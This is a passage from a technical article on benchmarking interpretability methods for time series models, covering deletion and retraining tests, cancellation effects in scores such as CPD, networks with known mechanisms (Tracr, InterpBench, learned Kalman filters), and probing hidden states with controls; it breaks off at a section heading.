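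However, the new network can learn to use other inputs. For the forecaster that copies the value from 24 hours before, a perfect attribution gives its whole score to day 14, the last day. If we delete that day from every series and retrain, the new forecaster can copy from 48 hours before and do just as well. The perfect attribution then looks worthless, although the original forecaster depended entirely on the deleted values.

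The ROAR paper acknowledges that redundancy is a problem and that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that retraining therefore reveals properties of the dataset, such as how much redundant information it contains, rather than what the original network used.

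A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the deletions. If an attribution method tends to highlight early steps for one class and late steps for the other, the positions of the zeros reveal the class, and accuracy stays high after deletion. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this leak and an earlier remedy, which makes the gaps harder to detect by filling them with interpolated values and added noise.

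Retraining tests are still in use. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) keep the top-ranked time steps, set the others to zero, retrain four types of network, and average the accuracy as they restore more steps. On the fault-detection data, integrated gradients averaged 93.7% and a random ranking 73.9%. On animal sounds, integrated gradients did worse than the random ranking, averaging 63.7% against 67.9%.

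In one study of brain-wave data, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers restored the last of the time steps. They concluded that some steps count against the correct class. A leak could produce the same pattern. Because the attributions explain the predicted class, the positions of the steps present may reveal that class until the series is complete. A benchmark suite could check for this by training a network on the positions alone.

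Retraining also takes a lot of compute, because each method needs a new network at every level of deletion. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) reduces this by training a single additional model on randomly masked histories and using it for all the tests. Masked inputs are familiar to this second model, but it is still not the model that the attributions explain.

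### Training the original network to expect gaps

Turbé and colleagues avoid training a second network by changing how they train the first. In each training batch, they replace a random share of every series, between 0% and 80%, with Gaussian noise, in blocks of one to seven steps. They then explain this network and test the explanations on the same network by inserting the same kind of noise at the top-ranked steps, so the altered series should resemble its training data.

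One study tested six attribution methods on three architectures and three datasets (one synthetic, one of heart traces and one for fault detection). Its main score is the area under the curve of the relative fall in predicted probability as the inputs ranked important are deleted. Shapley value sampling, a slow method that estimates SHAP scores, was best or joint best in eight of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset. KernelSHAP, a faster approximation, did worse than a random ranking in several combinations.

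The random ranking scored from 0.047 to 0.407, depending on the network and dataset, so a raw score of 0.35 would be good in one case and worse than chance in another.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the size of an attribution is meaningful. If the deleted steps hold 30% of the positive attribution, the score should fall in proportion. None of the methods met this standard consistently. They were much better at ranking steps than at measuring each step's contribution, a difference that a test based only on ranking can't detect.

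This training method has four limitations for a benchmark. It does not help with models that somebody else has already trained, which include most time series foundation models. Papadeas and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of classifiers that are not deep networks. It may also change what a network learns, because frequently removing part of the input favours reliance on several redundant cues, so the explanations may not apply to a network trained in the ordinary way. Finally, the blocks in the test still differ from those in training, because they cover whatever the attribution ranks highest instead of random positions.

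### When contributions cancel out

Even with an ideal replacement, deleting several inputs together can give the wrong answer because positive and negative contributions cancel, as Jang and colleagues showed in their ICML 2025 paper. Suppose that four inputs contribute +0.30, −0.28, +0.05 and +0.04 to an output, and that deleting an input removes its contribution. One attribution method correctly ranks the first two inputs highest, and another wrongly ranks the last two highest. Deleting the first two changes the output by only 0.02, while deleting the last two changes it by 0.09, so the wrong method gets the better score.

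| Top two inputs | Change when deleted together | Sum of changes when deleted one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30 and −0.28 (correct) | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| +0.05 and +0.04 (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If we delete both top inputs together, the wrong ranking scores better because their two large contributions almost cancel out. The correct ranking scores much better when we delete them one at a time and add up the absolute changes.

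Jang and colleagues turn the second approach into a score, cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

Here xₖ is the series without its k top-ranked values, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but deletes the lowest-ranked values first, so a lower CPP is better.

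The choice of score matters on real data. Jang and colleagues tested explanations on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, where the task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They ranked the input values by their integrated gradients scores, using either the absolute size of each score or the signed score, which puts the values most in favour of the prediction first. They then deleted the top 10% of values and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, which they call accuracy (lower is better).

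| Method | Accuracy after deleting 10% (lower is better) | CPD for 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, absolute size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Integrated gradients scored higher on accuracy than Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++, three recent methods designed for time series, only when the signs of its attributions were kept. The attributions themselves were the same in the signed and unsigned versions. On CPD, the unsigned version ranked above the signed one, and both ranked above the three specialised methods.

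The signed ranking is a valid way to find the inputs that support a prediction, whereas ranking by absolute size finds the inputs that affect it in either direction. A suite could score supporting and opposing values separately. *TimeSliver* includes a test of this sort, which deletes the 2% or 5% of steps that most oppose the prediction. This should make the network more confident.

CPD can be manipulated too. Jang and colleagues warn that a method can inflate it by alternating between positive and negative values. For example, suppose a network adds four contributions of +2, +2, −2 and −2 and converts the total into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. The probability starts at 0.5, and all four inputs are equally important. Deleting both positive inputs first takes it to 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and back to 0.5, and these changes add up to 0.96. Alternating the signs takes it to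 0.12, 0.5, 0.12 and 0.5, and the changes add up to 1.52. The second ranking is no more accurate, but it keeps the network in the range where the probability changes most. To prevent this, a suite should do the ranking itself, using absolute scores and breaking ties at random.

CPD also depends on the replacement value. When 10% of the values in the MIMIC-III data were replaced with zeros, Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, scored 0.597, ahead of Gradient SHAP at 0.522. When averages replaced them instead, both methods scored 0.250. TIMING uses zero as its reference value, so the comparison with zeros may favour it.

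### Do deletion scores agree with planted signals?

If a deletion test measures whether an attribution is correct, it should agree with the known answer on synthetic data, but the evidence so far suggests it may not. On the synthetic Switch-Feature dataset, Jang and colleagues found that ContraLSP recovered the planted values better than TIMING, with a recall score of 0.85 against 0.43 and slightly higher precision. Yet TIMING scored higher on CPD, a deletion metric, with 0.208 against 0.158.

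Baer and colleagues examined this disagreement in more detail in their study of planted signals. They made eight datasets from four patterns: a level shift, a pulse, a wave and a trend. In four of the datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset and applied three attribution methods: gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion.

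They scored every attribution with the corrected AUPR, which measures how well it recovered the planted window, and with the degradation score. For the degradation score, they deleted as many time steps as the planted pattern contained, replacing the values with zero or with noise from the same distribution as the background.

On average, the planted-signal score was higher for class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The differences between classes could be large. For feature occlusion on ResNet, with waves of different strength and zeros as the replacement, the planted-signal score was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1, while the degradation scores were 0.56 and 0.23. Across individual series, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on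 the dataset and class.

The averages hide a difference between the networks. For feature occlusion on InceptionTime with zeros, the degradation score favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, in line with the planted-signal score. The disagreement between the two scores therefore depends on the network, not on the deletion test alone.

Neither score can reliably validate the other. The planted-signal score is valid only if the network uses the whole window, which it may not. In the deletion test, removing the pattern leaves a series that belongs to neither class, because every training series contained a pattern. The network could assign that series to either class, which may affect one class's score more than the other's. Baer and colleagues tested only single-channel series with one local pattern each, so the two scores may disagree more or less on more complex data.

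### Which deletion tests to keep

Deletion tests are still useful because they can be run on the actual model with real data. A suite should keep two of them. The first deletes inputs one at a time, or in small blocks, from the top and from the bottom of the ranking, and adds up the changes in the output. The second keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether the output is preserved. Both should run on the original frozen model. For networks that the suite trains itself, it could add a second version trained with random gaps, as Turbé and colleagues propose, and report its results separately. Retraining tests belong in a different category because they measure how much information the data contain.

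Each test needs several controls:

- Random and reversed rankings. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses both, on the same frozen classifier. The random ranking should delete blocks of the same length as the attribution does, because scattered gaps and continuous ones disturb a series in different ways.
- For forecasters, a ranking that simply puts the most recent values first. Islam and Fox found that most methods favour recent values and the same hour on the previous day, so a method should have to beat this simple rule.
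- At least three replacements, including a realistic segment and one that none of the attribution methods uses internally. For synthetic data, the generator can supply the original background. The suite should publish the result for each replacement, because an average would hide reversals like the one on Wafer.
- Separate results for each class, or for each forecast horizon, along with the spread between individual series.
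- The distance between the original and altered series, so that readers can see when a method scores well only because its deletions changed the series more.

With these controls, a failure is more informative than a success. If a ranking does no better than chance under every replacement, it is probably wrong about what the model uses, unless the inputs are so redundant that no deletion has much effect. If it does well under every replacement, the inputs it ranks highly do affect the output, but the test cannot show that the ranking identifies every such input or measures their contributions correctly.

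## How can a time series model with a known mechanism be built?

Planted signals and deletion tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot check a claim about the steps in between. Checking such a claim requires a network whose internal computation the testers know in advance.

### Two networks with the same forecasts

Suppose two small networks both forecast the next value of a series with the formula

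y = 0.6 x(t) + 0.3 x(t−1)

The lag network computes 0.6x(t) and 0.3x(t−1) separately and adds them. The difference network computes the average of the two values, m = (x(t) + x(t−1)) / 2, and their difference, d = x(t) − x(t−1). It then outputs 0.9m + 0.15d, which expands to the same formula. If x(t−1) is 1 and x(t) is 2, the lag network adds 1.2 and 0.3, while the difference network adds 1.35 and 0.15. Both forecast 1.5.

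The two networks give the same forecast for every possible input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Both have gradients of 0.6 and 0.3, and integrated gradients and every deletion test give them the same scores.

Activation patching does separate them. We run both networks on a second input, with x(t−1) = 5 and x(t) = 4, and copy one internal value at a time from that run into the original one:

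| Network | Value replaced | Old and new value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 0.6 x(t) | 1.2 → 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Lag | 0.3 x(t−1) | 0.3 → 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Difference | Average | 1.5 → 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Difference | Difference | 1 → −1 | 1.2 |

A researcher who believed that the difference network added two lag terms would expect a replacement to give 2.7, and neither does.

With this second input, both replacements in the lag network happen to give 2.7, so a researcher who had mixed up the two terms would not notice. If the second input is instead x(t−1) = 5 and x(t) = 2, replacing the first term gives 1.5 and replacing the second gives 2.7. A benchmark should therefore use many replacement inputs.

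### Compiling a program into weights

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to specify it in advance. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A "select" operation, which marks the positions each position should draw on, becomes an attention pattern. An "aggregate" operation, which averages the values at the marked positions, becomes the output of that attention head. Calculations at a single position become a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

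A program for the forecaster that copies the value from 24 hours before would need three steps: compute the number of the hour to copy from, select that position, and aggregate the value there. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the hidden state and sets the weights so that each step takes its inputs from the right places. The model is not trained, so what every component does is known from the program.

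*Tracr* proposes compiled networks as test cases for interpretability tools. It also suggests replacing part of a trained network with a compiled part, to check whether researchers have understood the part it replaces. But it acknowledges that compiled networks are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

For a benchmark, the most important drawback of compiled networks is their lack of realism. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own directions in the hidden state, whereas trained networks often pack several features into the same directions. An explanation method could do well on a compiled network just by listing the nonzero weights.

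Tracr is also difficult to use for time series because it compiles programs for sequences of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It could suit the original Chronos, which rounds values to fixed levels, but not most newer forecasters, which work on patches of real numbers.

### Training a network to follow a chosen mechanism

A compromise is to choose the mechanism but let training find the weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, did this for 86 small transformers. They started from a causal model, a small graph of variables that specifies how each is computed from the others. They assigned each variable to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head, and left the other components unassigned. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, then uses three losses. If the causal model is the lag network from the example above, they work like this:

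1. The behaviour loss compares the transformer's ordinary output with the correct answer, 1.5.
2. The interchange loss patches one variable in the causal model, such as the term 0.3 x(t−1), and patches the assigned component of the transformer from the same second input. The causal model now gives 2.7, and the loss penalises the transformer for any other output.
3. The strictness loss patches an unassigned component. The output should stay at 1.5, and the loss penalises any change.

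An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacks the strictness loss, so an unassigned component can perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained networks with and without this loss. The networks trained without it passed the interchange test, but patching some unassigned components still changed their outputs. Such changes nearly disappeared in the networks trained with it.

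Of the 86 causal models, 85 are Tracr programs for tasks such as counting or reversing symbols. The other is a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2. The trained networks resemble ordinary networks much more closely than compiled ones do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how much the distribution of weights in one layer differed from that of an ordinarily trained network, where zero means the distributions are identical. The difference was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for theirs.

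### What InterpBench found about circuit discovery

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching connections one at a time and removing those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that selects which components to keep, and a variant selects connections instead. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and a variant uses integrated gradients. They scored each method on how well it ranked true connections above false ones.

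Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that researchers had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better. A randomly chosen ACDC result scores higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time, and higher than one from plain edge attribution patching 91% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the integrated gradients variant of edge attribution patching is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

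Circuits found by hand are weak reference answers. Patching a component inside the GPT-2 circuit changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching one early component, which the original study did not examine, changed nearly every output.

However, the ranking of methods may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found unusually small gradients, possibly because they trained the networks until these passed every patching test. This could explain why plain edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, did badly. ACDC uses the same kind of intervention as the training. A method could therefore fail on these networks and still work on ordinary ones.

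### The problem with numerical outputs

A small change inside a network usually leaves a classifier's label the same, but it slightly alters a forecast. Gupta and colleagues therefore needed a threshold for numerical outputs, and they ignored changes below 0.05. Only two of their 16 main tasks have numerical outputs, and those two have the least convincing circuits.

One of the two numerical tasks is to report the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". This is a running average, so it is the closest task in the evaluation to a time series filter. When Gupta and colleagues patched unassigned components one at a time, at most 9% of outputs changed by 0.05 or more. But replacing all the unassigned components with their averages at once changed every output by at least that much. Only 28.9% of outputs were within 0.1 of the original, and 84.1% within 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other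 numerical task, 52.5% of outputs stayed within 0.05. The classification networks kept between 63% and 100% of their answers.

Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many values at once can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which would disturb ordinary networks too. The unassigned components might also contribute jointly, and the strictness loss could miss this because it patched only one component at a time. For 69 networks added later, they patched a random half of the unassigned components together, to stop some from acting as backups for others.

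A time series suite should use this later version. It should also scale the tolerance to the forecast error, since a fixed threshold of 0.05 would be too strict for electricity demand measured in megawatts and too loose for a series that varies by 0.1. Reporting the share of forecasts preserved at several tolerances would show how exact each network's mechanism is.

### Networks whose solution can be derived

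Some networks are simple enough for mathematics to show what they can compute. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied a single attention head without the rest of the transformer. With two past values, and leaving out a constant, its forecast is

y = w (α₁ x(t) + α₂ x(t−1))

where w is a learned output weight and the attention weights α₁ and α₂ are positive and add up to 1. This is an autoregression, a forecast from a weighted sum of past values, except that the attention weights can change with the input. To produce 0.6 x(t) + 0.3 x(t−1), the head needs attention weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and an output weight of 0.9. It can't give the two values coefficients with opposite signs, because w multiplies both.

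Duthé and colleagues trained such heads to forecast the position of a weight vibrating on a spring. With a stiff spring and 25 samples a second, the correct coefficients have the same sign (−0.44 and −0.98), and the head reproduced the vibration at the right frequency. With a softer spring, the coefficients have opposite signs, and the head missed the resonance. Using two heads with opposite output weights solved the problem.

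A derivation like this can refute an explanation. If a method reports that a single head of this type computes the difference between two neighbouring values, the method is wrong. To confirm an explanation, researchers still have to check the trained weights.

The same study shows how much history a network needs. Two weights connected by springs have four unknowns, a position and a speed for each. A network that received only the position of one weight could forecast that position from four past values but not from three.

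### Learning a Kalman filter

Many series are noisy readings of something nobody measures directly. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering, keeps an estimate of the hidden quantity and corrects it with each new reading. If s is the hidden state and r the reading, and there are no control inputs, the model of the data is

s(t+1) = A s(t) + noise

r(t) = C s(t) + noise

and the filter updates its estimate ŝ by

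ŝ(t+1) = A ŝ(t) + F (r(t) − C ŝ(t))

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The gain F determines how much to correct the estimate, and depends on how noisy the readings are compared with the hidden state.

For example, suppose the hidden state is the level of electricity demand, A and C are both 1, and F is 0.4. If the estimate is 400 megawatts and the meter reads 460, the new estimate is 400 + 0.4 × 60 = 424. After a second reading of 460, it is 438.4. The estimate is a weighted sum of past readings, with weights of 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on, starting with the latest. All readings before the latest ten have a combined weight of only 0.6%, so a network that receives a fixed window of recent values can approximate the filter very closely.

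*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer linear network learns to estimate a system's hidden state. The first layer compresses a window of past readings and control inputs into a few numbers, and the second predicts the next readings from them. The proof requires a linear system with Gaussian noise, enough data, the right number of hidden units, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. Under these conditions, the first layer's outputs match the Kalman filter's state estimates up to an invertible linear transformation, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the amount of training data.

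In simulations, Sattar and colleagues fitted this transformation and measured how much of the variance in the Kalman estimates the hidden units explained. On average, they explained 99.8% or more for random systems with four hidden states, over 99% for a model of an underwater vehicle and about 98% for an aircraft. For one of the aircraft's ten states, they explained only 82% to 84%.

These networks have a precise reference answer, but two things restrict what a benchmark can test. Because of the linear transformation, a hidden unit may hold a mixture of states, so the question of which unit represents demand has no right answer. The network also computes each estimate afresh from a window of readings, whereas a Kalman filter updates the previous estimate. An explanation that describes a running estimate would therefore be wrong about the procedure, even though its values would be right.

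Time series foundation models have a harder task, because they must work out the rules of a new series from the series itself. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer can do this for series in which each value is a fixed matrix times the previous value, plus noise. The paper constructs weights that make successive layers carry out successive steps of a least-squares calculation. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length of the series. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of single-layer networks, the error stays above a fixed minimum however long the series is.

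The proof does not show that training would produce these weights, but a benchmark could use the constructed network directly. Cole and colleagues also mention a construction by Goel and Bartlett (2024) in which a transformer represents a Kalman filter.

### What good reconstruction failed to guarantee

Neuroscientists have a similar problem. They fit models to recordings of brain activity and want to know whether the models follow the same rules as the brain. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, released a preprint that tests such models on simulated recordings from artificial networks. The published version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (October 2026), expands the tests from three tasks to five. They work as follows:

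1. Train a recurrent network on a task. In the simplest, the network receives positive and negative pulses on three channels and has to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each.
2. Take the activity of its hidden units and turn it into simulated nerve signals with random noise.
3. Fit a second model to these signals without showing it the original network.
4. Compare the two.

The toolkit has three main scores, each with a maximum of 1. Rate R² measures how well the fitted model reproduces the signals without their noise. State R² measures how well a linear function of the original network's hidden states predicts those of the fitted model. This score falls if the fitted model contains activity that the original lacks. When the fitted model also has to infer the inputs, Input R² measures how closely the inferred inputs match the true ones.

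State R² is not enough on its own. A fitted model that recovered only two of the three remembered signs could get a perfect score, because the original's hidden states would predict everything in the fitted model. Rate R² would reveal the omission.

Versteeg and colleagues found several ways for a model with good reconstruction to be wrong. In one task, the model with the best reconstruction was one of the most misleading. The original network in this task stores a stimulus by shifting the timing of an oscillation. As the fitted models got larger, their Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but their State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and their hidden states suggested a different mechanism, in which the stimulus changes the strength of the activity instead of its timing.

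In the three-channel memory task, the original network's hidden state settles at one of eight points, one for each combination of signs. Some models that had to infer the inputs produced almost the same hidden states but had no such points. Their inferred inputs contained the memory and pushed the hidden state to the right place at every step. This error was visible in the input R² but not in the reconstruction.

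In an arm-reaching task, even a linear model that had failed on simpler tasks seemed to recover the original model's hidden states. It had received the true inputs, including hand position and muscle lengths, which already contained much of the structure.

Similarly, if researchers fit a simpler model to a forecasting model's predictions and hidden states, a close match would not show that the two work the same way, particularly if both receive informative inputs such as temperature or the time of day.

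The mechanisms of the toolkit's original networks are less fully known than those of compiled networks, because the designers chose the task and ordinary training found the solution. Anyone can inspect the equations and check whether another model has the same dynamics, but the equations do not show what each part does. Earlier research has explained this for the three-channel memory, while Versteeg and colleagues say that the computation behind the arm task is still poorly understood.

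### Certainty and realism

Nobody can be sure what a network has learned from ordinary training. Forcing a network to follow a chosen mechanism removes much of that doubt, but may make it unlike the networks that people want to explain.

Gupta and colleagues measured this difference by removing the components that ACDC rejected and recording how accuracy changed as ACDC became stricter. Over five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.57 with those for compiled networks and 0.80 with those for Gupta and colleagues' own networks. Training without the strictness loss raised the second correlation to 0.86, so the extra certainty that this loss provides may make the networks less realistic, although they consider the difference between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support a firm claim.

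The two-layer transformer in Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, is at the realistic end. They trained it on a series from one physical system and found that it could forecast series from others. They concluded that it reconstructs the new system's state from several past values, then forecasts from estimated probabilities of moving between states. Their evidence is that the amount of history the network effectively used grew in proportion to the new system's complexity, and that its transition probabilities had similar long-term behaviour to the true ones.

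This account of a network whose mechanism nobody designed is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the forecasts, and two different mechanisms can produce the same forecasts. If a benchmark used the account as its reference answer, it would penalise a method that found an error in it.

For some tests, it can be enough to know how several models should be ordered, without knowing the mechanism of any of them. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, trained recurrent networks on a task made up of simpler ones. Some networks had already been trained on all of the simpler tasks, some on only a few and some on none. Earlier work predicted that the more of this training a network had, the more its dynamics would resemble those of a network trained on the full task. Of three similarity measures,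 only dynamical similarity analysis, which the toolkit also includes, put the networks in that order.

A suite should include compiled, specially trained and ordinary networks for the same task, and report results for each type separately. If a method succeeds on the compiled network and fails on the specially trained one, it probably depends on clean weights. If it fails only on the specially trained network, the small gradients described above are a possible cause.

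### When several explanations fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that even a perfect score does not identify a unique explanation. In small networks, it found several circuits that reproduced the full network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. It also found that several algorithms passed every patching test, and that a single algorithm could match more than one part of the hidden state.

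In the difference network, for example, the components hold the average and the difference, so patching either one alone contradicts the lag explanation. But a researcher who can change both at once, in any combination, can replace x(t−1) = 1 with 5 and keep x(t) = 2 by setting the average to 3.5 and the difference to −3. The output is then 0.9 × 3.5 − 0.15 × 3 = 2.7, as the lag explanation predicts. Both explanations now pass, because each pair of internal values is a linear transformation of the other.

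Even when we build the network ourselves and know which mechanism we put in, another description may predict the result of every intervention equally well. Marking that description wrong would reward guessing our choice of words.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points to a framework that requires explanations to meet several complementary criteria. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the components responsible for a behaviour from explaining what each one does. A benchmark could score these two steps separately, since a method may find the right components but misinterpret them.

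A third response is to treat all equivalent versions of the hidden states as one answer, as engineers do in control theory. They have long known that the hidden states of a linear system can be identified only up to an invertible transformation, as in the result of Sattar and colleagues, and this does not make the filter less useful.

A suite can do the same if it specifies which interventions are permitted. Only one of the two explanations of the difference network is right if submitters may patch only whole components, but both should get full marks if submitters may patch any direction in the hidden state. Explanations that predict different results for any permitted intervention are not equivalent, and the suite can run that intervention to test which is right.

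Redundancy also creates ambiguity, because when two heads do the same job, several circuits work equally well. Strict training reduces this redundancy by penalising backups. But InterpBench assigns variables to whole attention heads and doesn't control how each head computes its result, so it can't score claims about the parts of a head.

### Five mechanisms to build

Time series models need their own known mechanisms, ideally in order of difficulty. The table gives five, with a patching test for each.

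| Mechanism | Internal values to fix in advance | Patching test | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a lag | The copied value | Take the copied value from another series; the forecast should change to it | A language-task network in InterpBench has a head that copies from the previous position |
| Seasonal repetition | The length of the cycle; the copied value | Take the cycle length from a series with a 12-hour cycle; the network should copy from 12 hours before instead of 24 | Probably new |
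| Change detection | The levels before and after; whether a change occurred | Take the "change" value from a series without one; the forecast should return to the long-run average | InterpBench has a network that labels trends as rising, falling or constant; a forecaster would probably be new |
| Filtering | The estimate of the hidden state | Raise the estimate and follow the next few forecasts | Linear networks with a proven solution; transformer constructions |
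| Cross-channel gating | A gate; one candidate forecast from each of two channels | Take the gate from another series; the forecast should switch to the other channel | Probably new for forecasters; the toolkit has a recurrent network with an input that selects one of 15 tasks |

When each value is a token, one attention head can copy a lag. In a model that groups hourly data into patches of 64 values, the last patch already contains the previous day, so the network can repeat it without attending to any other patch. But a weekly lag of 168 hours requires 40 values from one earlier patch and 24 from the patch after it. The suite should include both lags, because the same rule leads to different mechanisms.

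If every training series has a 24-hour seasonal cycle, a network can repeat the pattern by learning a fixed lag, always copying the value from 24 hours before. To test whether a network can work out the cycle length from the data, the training series need cycles of different lengths.

The demand series with the new factory is an example of change detection. The causal model compares the levels before and after a possible change. If they differ enough, it forecasts around the recent level of 460 megawatts. Otherwise, it forecasts around the average of the whole series, 421 megawatts. Patching only the "change" value from a series without a factory should therefore lower the forecast to about 421. The comparison requires subtraction, so the result of Duthé and colleagues implies that a single attention head of the kind they studied would not be enough.

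The filtering test can distinguish the two procedures described earlier. Suppose the gain is 0.4 and we raise the estimate by 10. In a recurrent network that updates its previous estimate, the next three forecasts should rise by 10, 6 and 3.6. In a network that recomputes the estimate from a window of readings, only the first forecast should change.

A gating mechanism needs training data in which one channel determines which of two others matters. The switching dataset of Barić and colleagues has this structure, but it fixes only the rule that generates the data, not the mechanism a trained network uses. Strict training could give the gate its own component in the network. Testing methods on a weak version, in which the gate changes the forecast only slightly, would show how small an effect they can detect.

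For each mechanism, the suite should also contain a second network that makes the same forecasts in a different way, as the lag and difference networks do. An explanation method that gives the same account of both has described their shared function but not their mechanisms. Some networks should also combine several mechanisms. Each InterpBench network has only one, whereas a model that forecasts electricity demand may have to repeat a cycle, detect a change and filter out noise in the same forecast.

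## If a property can be read from a model's hidden states, does it shape the forecast?

Chronos-2 and TimesFM learned their internal mechanisms in training, so a benchmark has no reference circuit for them. But researchers can choose the input series. If they generate a series that rises by 0.2 per step, they can train a probe to read that slope from the hidden states. They can also raise the slope to 0.4 and see whether the forecast gets steeper, a test that often gives a different result from the probe.

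### How probing works

To probe for trend slope, researchers run the frozen model on thousands of series with known slopes and fit a linear function that predicts the slope from each layer's pooled hidden states. The series should also vary in every other respect, such as level and noise. Pooling can mean averaging over all positions or joining the vectors from a few of them. Researchers fit the probe on one part of the data, choose the best layer on a second and measure accuracy on a third.

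The same procedure works for the frequency of a cycle and for the autoregressive coefficient φ in x(t) = φ x(t−1) + noise, which determines how long a disturbance lasts.

Pandey and colleagues (2025) probed Chronos and MOMENT for seven concepts: autoregressive dependence, level shifts, random walks, mixtures of sine waves, time-warped sine waves, trends and changes in variance. The probe's error stopped falling after about the second layer for most concepts, but kept falling in later layers for changes in variance. The error was lower for Chronos than for MOMENT on every concept.

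Probes trained on single concepts had higher errors when applied, unchanged, to series that combined two. A probe that works on pure trends may therefore fail on the electricity demand series, which has both a daily cycle and a level shift.

Comparing layers or models shows where a property is easiest to read, but not how much the trained network contributed. That takes controls.

### Four controls

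A linear probe on the raw input shows what a linear function can recover without any network. The least-squares slope of a series is a fixed weighted sum of its values, so a linear probe can compute it from the raw series. In a study of nine foundation models, Yang and colleagues found that such a probe scored 1.00 for trend slope. It scored zero for autoregressive dependence (φ), while probes on the models' hidden states scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Estimating φ requires multiplying neighbouring values, which a linear function can't do. A probe given those products would probably do well, so the raw-input control should also include standard statistical estimates.

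Shuffled labels show what score a probe can get by chance. Untrained networks are a stricter control, because even random layers transform the input in ways that can make a property easier to read.

One of the probes that Mavani and colleagues trained on Toto's hidden states predicted whether the interval between measurements was short or medium. The table compares it with their controls. The scores are averages of precision and recall over the two classes (macro-F1), and 1 is perfect:

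| Source of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Toto's hidden states | 0.766 |
| Best of four models trained on the raw series | 0.633 |
| Toto with its layers in the wrong order | 0.567 |
| Toto with random weights | 0.547 |
| Toto's hidden states, with shuffled labels | 0.486 |
| Six summary statistics of the latest patch | 0.409 |

Toto's score is 0.280 higher than the score with shuffled labels, but a model trained on the raw series achieves about half of that gain. The raw-series models had only 500 training series, so the remaining gap does not prove that the raw series lacks the information. For another label, the part of the computer system that a series came from, Toto and the best raw-series model scored almost the same, at 0.484 and 0.482.

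The fourth control is the best estimate that anyone could make from a finite, noisy history. Suppose a history has 256 values, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error of the least-squares slope is

10 / √Σ(t − 128.5)² = 10 / 1,182 = 0.0085

and the correlation between the best estimate and the true slope is

√(0.02² / (0.02² + 0.0085²)) = 0.92

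A probe with a correlation of 0.90 is therefore close to the best possible. Yang and colleagues divide the probe's correlation by the best possible one and call the result accessibility, which is 0.98 here. For most other properties, their best estimate also uses facts the model doesn't receive, such as the noise level or the phase of a cycle, so an accessibility of 1 may be impossible.

### Aionoscope: what is present, and how much of it

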